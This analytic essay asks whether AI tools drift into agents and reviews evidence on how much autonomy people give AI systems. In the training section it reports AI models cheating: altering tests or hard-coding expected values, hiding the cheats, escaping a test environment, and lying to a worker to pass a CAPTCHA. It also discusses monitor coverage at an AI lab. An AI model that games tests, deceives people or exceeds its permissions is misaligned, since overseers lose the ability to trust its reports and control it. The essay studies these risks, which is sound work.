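Suppose a delivery company asks an AI tool how to reduce late deliveries on a budget of $200,000. Hiring four dispatchers would use the whole budget and cut late deliveries from 10% to 6%. Letting the AI reassign drivers by itself would cost $20,000 and cut them to 3%. A tool that ranks the plans accurately would put the second first, even if it had no desire for power. Armstrong expects plans like the second to look better as AI becomes smarter. He adds that they may not be so easy to recognise, because a complicated plan could turn the tool into an agent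 as a side effect.

However, proposing a plan is different from pursuing it. If the manager rejects the second plan and hires the dispatchers, the software does nothing to stop her. One commenter on Armstrong's essay argued that a tool told to do a finite task and then stop would not create an agent, because the agent would carry on, violating the instruction. The reply was that a tool can obey the instruction "suggest a plan and stop" and still suggest a plan that makes it an agent. This is correct, but the danger then lies in what people do with the suggestion.

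Armstrong also says that the tool might hide this part of its plan, depending on the preferences its programmers had given it. This is a much stronger claim, because a system that misleads people to get them to adopt its plan is already pursuing that plan. The possibility of deception therefore cannot explain how a tool without goals came to have them.

A milder danger is that the tool finds a cheap solution that changes the tool itself. Another commenter described a machine with two modules, each for a different type of problem. When its owner asks it to solve a problem of the first type as cheaply as possible, it sells the second module on eBay to cover part of the cost. The owner may need that module later, but the request covered only the current problem. A developer could rule out plans that alter the adviser or its permissions, but only when someone can recognise that a plan would do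 this.

The discussion under *Tools want to become agents* includes the concession that the argument holds in a toy example, and that the real question is how far it generalises. One participant asked how anyone would stop people from gradually turning a tool into more of an agent when each small addition seems like a good idea at the time. Armstrong's argument is probably most useful here, for explaining one more reason owners might hand over control. Their own adviser may recommend it, and may be right about the delivery times.

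### Training

Soares, who co-wrote a book with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the dangers of superhuman AI, thinks that AI systems will acquire wants as they become able to finish long tasks. He uses "want" in a behaviourist sense. A system wants an outcome if it keeps steering back towards it when something gets in the way, whether or not the system has feelings. Soares thinks it would be contradictory, or at least extremely surprising, for an AI to succeed at long tasks without showing more of this behaviour.

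The longer a task is, the more likely a system is to meet an obstacle that nobody foresaw. If each step has a 1% chance of presenting one, a system that can only follow a fixed recipe will complete a 20-step task 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), but a 200-step task only 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). A system that can get around 95% of these obstacles will complete the longer task about 90% of the time. Training a system to finish long tasks therefore also trains it to get around obstacles, some of which may be limits that people set on purpose.

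This is a good argument that capable agents will be persistent within a task, but not that they will carry a goal from one task to the next. A model writing a novel might plan far enough ahead to plant a clue in chapter 2 for a discovery in chapter 20, yet have no goals for the book once it is written. An agent that looks for a second backup disk after someone unplugs the first is trying to finish the backup, but it may do nothing to ensure that it can make next week's. Omohundro's drives depend on goals that extend far enough into the future for survival and resources to be worth pursuing.

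*Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes the related claim that AI systems "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. Developers reward results and strengthen whatever produced them, rather than writing a model's behaviour line by line. This can reinforce cheating. If a model makes 100 attempts at a programming problem, 30 might solve it properly, 10 might pass the tests by returning the expected answers, and 60 might fail. When the reward depends only on passing, 10 of the 40 attempts that training reinforces are cheats.

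The supplement gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in early 2025. Anthropic reported that the model sometimes returned the values a test expected, or changed the test, instead of writing a general solution. Some users said that it hid the cheats in other files. OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, told a worker that it had a vision impairment so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out robots.

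These cases are decent evidence that training can produce behaviour that neither the developer nor the user asked for, but weaker evidence of drive, since a person had set each task and the model found an improper way to complete it. The cheating could come from a habit of making tests pass, which would not give a model a reason to do anything when there is no test. Later controlled tests, in which agents break explicit limits, address this question more directly.

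In another of the supplement's examples, language models told to say "I don't know" sometimes invent an answer anyway, apparently because an invented answer looks more like the text they learned from. We would expect this from a system that predicts text, and it is hard to see what goal inventing an answer would serve.

### Predictors and the characters they imitate

A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text. To continue a story about a general who wants to take a city, it has to represent what the general wants and how he might get it. The general pursues a goal, but the model would write his surrender just as readily if the story called for one. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds set out a version of the view that an AI assistant is another character, which later training makes the model play consistently.

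The predictor view explains why the same model can seem ambitious in one conversation and passive in the next, which is hard to explain if the model has one fixed goal. But it gives limited reassurance about what an agent will do, because a model imitating a character who steals a password can cause a real theft if software carries out its commands. A program can also prompt a model for a plan, execute the plan, feed back the results and repeat. The combined system may then steer persistently towards an outcome even if the model has no goals.

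The view also applies best to models trained only to predict. Barak's estimate that prediction took up nearly all the computation was for GPT-3.5, and developers have since put much more effort into rewarding models for completed tasks. Such training could make the model better at playing a helpful character, or it could turn the predictor into something that aims at rewarded outcomes. The two would behave much the same on training tasks but differently in new situations where the character's values and the reward favor different actions.

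### Measurements of goal-directedness

Researchers have tried to measure how goal-directed a system is. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from how much better one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. Take a mouse that chooses between two doors, with cheese behind one of them at random. If it picks the door with the cheese 80% of the time, the best forecast based on that goal improves on guessing by an average of:

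0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1 bit, and a mouse that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always takes the left door also scores 0, because the cheese is there only half the time. That same mouse would score 1 bit for the goal of going left, so Shah's objection still applies if researchers pick the goal after watching the mouse. The measure is informative when they name the goal first and then move the cheese.

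Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, studied how fully models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic use their abilities towards a goal that someone gives them. They tested the relevant abilities separately in subtasks, then compared them with what the model achieved on tasks that required gathering information, making a mental effort and carrying out a plan. In invented numbers, a model whose abilities should earn it 90 points, where random choices earn 50, might actually earn 70. It has then used half of what it could have added:

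(70 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.5

Most of the models were not fully goal-directed by this standard. Each model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts meant to motivate it made only a moderate difference. This suggests that a model can be capable of a task and still not try very hard at it, which counts against the idea that drive comes automatically with ability. But the study covers only goals that people assigned, so it cannot show whether a model has goals of its own. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence about systems that developers have since trained on much longer tasks.

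### Scientist AI

Even if the usual training produces goals, developers could train a different kind of system. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, and his co-authors propose Scientist AI, a system that explains the world without acting in it. One part generates theories that could explain the available data. Another part answers questions by weighing what the theories imply, so its answers account for how uncertain the theories are.

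The authors suggest using the system to help with research, and also as a check on AI agents. For each action an agent proposes, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate were too high. Averaging over theories can make a large difference here. Imagine that one theory, with a 90% chance of being right, gives the action a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and a rival theory, with a 10% chance of being right, puts it at 40%:

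0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.0409

The overall probability is about 4%, so a 1% limit would block the action. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would have allowed it.

The proposal answers the training argument in principle, because a system trained to give accurate probabilities is not rewarded for bringing about outcomes or getting round obstacles in the world. But a forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure, so a system rewarded for the accuracy of forecasts that people have seen could learn to make forecasts that come true because people believe them. Developers would have to train the system without rewarding this influence.

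The 2025 paper presents a design and a research plan but does not report a working system at the scale of the leading language models. If Gwern is right that systems learn better when they can choose their own actions, a Scientist AI might also cost more to train to the same ability. It would also be easy to misuse, because anyone with access could ask which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry it out, report the result and ask again. A short program could do this without a person.

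## Experiments on keeping or removing the human

Gwern expects human reviewers eventually to add more errors than they fix, and this seems to have happened years ago in "advanced chess", where players consult a program during the game. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes how the human's role shrank. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s the program did most of the playing, and people who were not grandmasters won games by choosing well among the moves it suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, decided more and more games. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game.

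Chess is an unusually favourable case for removing people, because the rules never change and both sides accept the result. The chess evidence also comes from tournaments, where nobody controlled who teamed up with which program. Gwern suspects that airline pilots may also do more harm than good, since human error now causes the overwhelming majority of accidents. But accident records are weak evidence for this because they leave out the crashes that pilots prevented.

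### People and AI on the same task

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The tasks and scoring varied, so the researchers converted the results into 370 effect sizes on a common scale called Hedges' g. Apart from a small correction for sample size, it is:

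g = (average score of the team − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means that the team did 5 points better.

| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The same, for creation tasks | +0.19 |
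| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 |

People choose from a fixed set of options in a decision task and produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image, in a creation task. The gain on creation tasks was estimated from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task probably is not.

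In one set of experiments in the pool, adding people to the AI lowered accuracy on a task the AI did better alone and raised it on a task people did better alone. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the team 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the team 90%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

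The average result supports Gwern's view of reviewers, at least for decisions that AI already makes better than people. But comparing a team with "the better of the two" is a demanding test, because a manager may not know in advance which will be better. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those teams were slightly ahead on average, but three experiments are far too few to establish an advantage.

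Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier pool. Teams again did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. Most of the researchers had not tested the AI alone, so the 0.35 figure comes from only 171 effect sizes. Without eight outlying experiments it drops to 0.20, so there is little reason to think that teams have become worse since 2024.

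Teams in the new pool did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. This is a promising lead, but the researchers looked at many such factors without correcting for multiple comparisons, and experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data for *AutoAnalysis*, and people checked small samples. A separate agent, built on another company's model, also checked the numbers from 30 papers and found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. That makes a very high error rate unlikely, but if one paper in 20 contained a wrong number, there would still be a 21% chance that a sample of 30 included none of those papers.

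Both meta-analyses compare human-AI teams with people or AI working alone, and neither compares an AI tool with an agent that can search, run code or send messages.

### Tools and the software around a model

Gwern's technical argument was that systems reason better when they can act. A direct test would give one model the same questions with and without tools such as web search, with the same computing budget each time. A comparison involving GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, comes fairly close. It used ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that measures how efficiently a model learns to solve unfamiliar puzzle environments, and varied the harness, which is the software that feeds information to the model and carries out its moves. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% with another called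 a Provider Adapter. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher score.

Astra could act in both conditions, so the 37-point difference is little evidence of whether acting improves reasoning. It does show that an experiment with a poor harness can badly understate what an agent could do without help. Astra also took an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than human solvers, so a person who had to approve each move would probably have slowed it down without improving the result. However, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, points out that the benchmark's closed, predictable puzzles lack the open-ended complexity of the real world.

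### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by their time horizon, the length of task they can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, which indicates how hard the task is for people. An agent usually completes a two-hour task in much less than two hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes.

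METR sets out its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three people take 1, 2 and 4 hours, that is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR checks the runs for cheating and fits a logistic curve, which gives the probability of success for each length of task. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve uses the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is:

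p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Suppose that h is 4 hours and b is 1:

| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour |
| 90% | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 2.4 minutes |

The lower rows are the relevant ones for a firm that wants to leave an agent unsupervised. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but no 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace. Even so, an agent with a 50% horizon of several hours might be dependable only on tasks that take a person a few minutes.

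How much this matters depends on whether the owner can easily tell when a run has failed. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and an automatic test catches every failure. If the runs were independent, at least one of five would succeed 97% of the time. In practice, retrying helps less. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that an agent using GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, five runs raise its overall success rate from 50% to only about 66%. Without a test, someone has to read the results to find the good one.

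METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its success rate never falls to 50% within the data, and METR has to extend the curve beyond them. Suppose a model completes 70% of 16-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is about 37 hours if the curve's slope, b, is 1, and about 66 hours if b is 0.6. A handful of long tasks could easily change b by that much.

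In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that leading models can complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

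The update also included tasks that call for judgment, and the models did much worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Most METR tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored by software, which makes them much tidier than ordinary work. An employee who knows a company's code may finish in 20 minutes what takes one of METR's contractors two hours, so the horizon is closer to what a new hire could do. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance is substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when software scores it.

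### Agents on open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work that has no automatic score. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model usually receives. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model use, separate credits for experiments, and full access to a computer and the web. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agent's work as if it had been submitted to the conference.

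The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but they rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

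The agents failed mainly in deciding what to do next. The one studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent much of the remaining time on a paper arguing that what it had been asked to find did not exist. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious faults, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

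A rerun of the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model and agent software had much the same result. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own ways of answering the question. Kirgis and his co-authors disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. Both papers seem to have been poor enough that a neutral reviewer would have rejected them too, but why they failed is more open to dispute. Some of the co-authors blame poor reasoning instead of a lack of creativity.

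The experiment never paired an agent with a person, so it cannot show how much a person would have helped. But the agents handled thousands of smaller steps competently and went wrong at a few decisions about direction. A researcher who spent an hour with the agent on the first evening might have saved days of work on a weak idea. Having the researcher approve each command would have taken far longer and probably helped less.

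*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports how often OpenAI's researchers intervened in tasks they had given to coding agents. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

When a researcher intervenes in a task, the agent might have succeeded anyway. She may have corrected a serious mistake, or just changed her mind about the request. Suppose 60 of 100 tasks succeed, and someone intervened in 35 of the 60. Without those interventions, the number of successes could have been anywhere from 25 to 60. To narrow this range, OpenAI would have to withhold help from some tasks at random.

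By November OpenAI was reporting how often its agents finished tasks without help. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimates that between March and October 2026 their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. That is a large increase for seven months, but agents left alone still failed at nearly two-thirds of the longer tasks. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. These are OpenAI's estimates of its own products, and for the September report an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

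OpenAI's models can finish week-long tasks in METR's tests, but Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and so exaggerate what agents can do in real work. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. The gap in ability between tests and real work is probably real, but the growth rates are harder to compare because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. If they give agents harder work as the agents improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

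### Costs, responsibility and work without a score

All of these experiments count successes, but the break-even rule for dropping review also depends on what each error costs. Suppose an AI system working alone makes 20 errors in 1,000 payments, and a team makes 30. If 19 of the system's errors cost $100 each and the other sends $200,000 to a fraudster, the system loses $201,900. If the team's errors all cost $100, the team loses $3,000. An experiment that reports only accuracy would still favour the system because it made fewer errors.

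Most of the experiments are also too short to detect changes in the people taking part. A reviewer who catches most errors in an afternoon-long study may catch fewer after two years of approving good work. *AutoAnalysis* does not measure this loss of skill, although Gwern's case for removing reviewers depends partly on it.

People may also stay involved because someone has to answer for the decision. If a bank refuses a loan, the applicant may want an explanation from a person who can reverse it. An accuracy score doesn't measure this benefit. Vaccaro and her co-authors accept that comparing a human-AI team with people alone can be the right test where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. In both of their meta-analyses, the teams did better than people alone.

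Some work has no agreed score. Kirgis and his co-authors studied just two papers because experts had to spend days on each review to judge open-ended research. In politics, even experts may disagree about what counts as a good result. If a town council has to choose between a bus lane and parking spaces, an AI system might predict the effect on traffic better than any councillor. Researchers could test those predictions, but the results wouldn't show whether the council should favour bus passengers or shopkeepers.

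## How much autonomy people give AI in use

Benchmarks measure what an agent can do on its own, but its owner may still insist on approving every step. If Gwern is right about the incentives, records of ordinary use should show people reviewing agents' work less as the agents improve. The break-even rule suggests they will start with work where mistakes are easy to find and undo. The most detailed records come from the companies that sell the agents.

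Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and from its public API, which thousands of customers use to build Claude models into their own software. Anthropic runs Claude Code itself, so its researchers could follow whole sessions and see when users stepped in. The API data cover a much wider range of work, but the researchers could see only separate tool calls, such as running a command or sending a message, and could not reliably tell which calls belonged to the same job.

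Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, so they had Claude score 998,481 randomly chosen API calls for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant that a mistake would have no consequences, and a 10 meant that it could do substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant that the agent appeared to be following explicit instructions, and a high one that it was operating independently. The researchers then averaged the scores over groups of similar calls.

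Anthropic set no fixed criteria for each score, so the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging any one of them. Even the comparisons can look odd. Showing patients' medical records to a user who asked for them scored 4.4 for risk, while trading cryptocurrency for profit scored only 2.2, though Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

### Longer runs and fewer approvals

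A turn in Claude Code begins when Claude starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, while the number of users was doubling. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same, so the increase came from a very small share of turns.

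The long turns grew steadily, without a jump when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. This may be right, but users might need weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would smooth out any jump. Turn length is also an imperfect measure of autonomy because a faster model finishes the same work sooner.

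By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. New users turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic attributes the rise to a gradual growth of trust. However, the figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic's study came out on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five or more a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to automate their work from the start.

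Experienced users interrupted Claude more often than new users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic suggests that these users had stopped approving each step and were watching for trouble instead. The higher rate is some evidence of active supervision, though experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction. The records can't show whether anyone was watching during the other 91% of turns.

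Most of the common reasons users interrupted Claude had little to do with danger. In 32% of interruptions the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It usually stopped to offer a choice of approaches or gather information, and only 11% of the time to request approval before acting.

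*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which combines interviews with a survey of software practitioners, finds that how closely they monitor an agent depends partly on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, how much time they have, and how tired they are. A busy or tired reviewer may skip a check that is still worthwhile, so fewer approval checks don't prove that the agent should have more autonomy.

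### How often a person is involved

On the public API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

The break-even rule roughly predicts this, since bad code is usually easy to detect and discard. But people seemed less involved in difficult work, where a mistake may be harder to spot. Claude found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic explains this as Gwern would, by saying that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps.

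The 73% figure is probably too high. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications, it was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes labeled a call as involving a human when none was. If one in ten of the calls labeled as involving a human were mislabeled, the true share would be about 66%. On the other hand, some customers may have reviewed the finished work in a system that Anthropic could not see.

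The 0.8% figure is a share of calls, and an agent can make many calls in one job, so the share of jobs that include an irreversible action may be higher. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a job with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰), but they probably cluster in certain jobs, such as writing to customers. Counting calls also gives most weight to the busiest agents, so an agent that edits a file 200 times counts 200 times as much as one that makes a single large payment. Some of the riskiest groups of calls were probably security tests, which Claude could not separate from real use.

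The study covers only Anthropic's models, up to early 2026, and Anthropic sells the agent it studied. The company also used the results to argue that regulators should not require people to approve every action, a position that suits its business. The argument may well be sound, but outsiders can't check the data behind it.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents the features of released products from an outside view, but not how people use them. It rates Claude Code's autonomy anywhere from L1 to L4 depending on the settings, so a single rating would mean little. In plan mode the product is close to a simple chatbot, while with auto-approval it can take many steps without asking.

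Since then, the upper limit of autonomy has risen. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes routines that run unattended on a schedule, and a classifier can approve actions instead of a person where that mode is available. One run can use up to a thousand copies of the agent. Anthropic's figures on turn length and approval come only from interactive sessions, so they exclude these unattended runs.

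### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) analyses about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each one to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

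Claude took around ten actions per instruction on average, and sometimes more than 100. It took about eight when the user kept control of execution and about 16 when Claude did most of the planning. It also did more per instruction for people who seemed to know the subject well, taking about 12 actions for experts and five for novices.

Sessions by people with at least intermediate knowledge met the study's strictest test of success 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. The people best able to judge the work also delegated more of it at a time. This fits Drexler's view that human involvement is often part of the service, and the trouble Kirgis's research agents had choosing a direction.

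Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. The share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. A mistake in operating software can affect a live service immediately, so people were giving agents more work where errors can be expensive. But the study leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. People probably make the fewest decisions in that kind of use.

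OpenAI's records show how much the answer depends on what is counted. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT with Codex, an OpenAI agent first built for programming. They measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. The figures below are from June 2026.

| | Individual accounts | Business accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
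| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | nearly all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

Most of OpenAI's customers still prefer a chatbot, but agents account for most of the tokens businesses use. The token count exaggerates the shift to agents because an agent writes a lot of text while it works, much of which nobody reads.

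Codex users are giving it larger tasks. Among individual users, the share who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Heavier use could explain part of this, since people who make more requests have more chances to make a large one. But if the mix of requests had stayed the same, each user would have had to send about 14 times as many to produce that rise, so the requests themselves very likely grew. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), a model estimated the hours from a 0.1% sample of users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. The figures count what people asked for, whether or not Codex succeeded.

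At OpenAI, the median employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours on 11 June. The heaviest 1% of users ran at least 71 hours of agent work in an average day, the equivalent of about three agents working around the clock. Nobody could follow all of that work as it happened. Johnston and colleagues warn that OpenAI is an unusually favourable setting, with cheap usage, a lot of internal training and staff who know the models well.

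Use is also spreading beyond programmers. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports over 5 million weekly users in June, about 20% of them knowledge workers outside software development. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the number of non-developers using Codex through business accounts had grown 189-fold since August 2025, which is only possible from a tiny base. The Next Web stresses that all of these figures come from the company that sells Codex. Another OpenAI report, which Hale (2026) covers in *'The EU’s next chapter in AI is agentic'*, claims that agent use is rising across Europe but still trails other markets.

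### Autonomy inside an AI company

AI companies will probably feel pressure to remove human reviewers earlier than most companies, because they have the best agents and compete on speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, because Claude produces more code than people can easily check. Anthropic describes this as an example of Amdahl's law. This is good evidence for one part of Gwern's economic argument, though a firm need not respond to a bottleneck by checking less.

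In September 2026 Anthropic began to report how much of its research Claude leads. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the measure uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

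The rise is striking but may exaggerate the change. Most of the work lies at AL3, just below the line, and the difference between "close direction" and "supervision" is a matter of judgment. A small change in how people worked, or in how the rater read their records, could have moved many tasks across that line. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that no standard method exists for such measurements and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

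Anthropic ran about 30,000 agents at a time on its main internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent could take it. The monitor blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. The block rate alone doesn't show how many others it should have blocked.

A second automated system reviewed transcripts afterwards, flagging roughly 100,000 a week for further automated checks and passing about 50 of those to people. Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per 1,000 were flagged, which implies that the system reviewed roughly 50 to 100 million a week and people looked at perhaps one in every one or two million. The researchers who had assigned the work would also have seen its results, but a company can truthfully say that it monitors every action even when its staff look at almost none of them.

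In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic writes that it would expect these numbers to shift if companies coordinated the pace of AI development, as its chief executive has urged. The company had already called for a verifiable way for several labs in several countries to slow down or temporarily pause together. It did not want to pause alone because that would only change which company was ahead.

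### Slow uptake outside software

Most other businesses have gone more slowly. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey for the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. The share of all respondents who attributed any effect on operating profit to AI also stayed flat, at 37%.

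The survey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, according to Diario TI's *Impacto financiero de la IA*. About 620 of them worked for large organisations, so a 13-point rise is probably too big to be chance. But "scaling" is the respondent's own description, and a firm could be scaling agents that wait for approval at every step. The flat profit figure slightly weakens the economic argument, since firms should eventually stop paying for agents that earn them nothing, though it may be too early to tell. Nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because agentic coding tools could build it in-house. That would save money, but firms may not attribute the savings to AI.

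Ara Kharazian, an economist at the corporate card company Ramp, reasoned that agents working by themselves would keep running on weekends. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that Sunday's share of businesses' weekly token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5% share of ordinary card transactions. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

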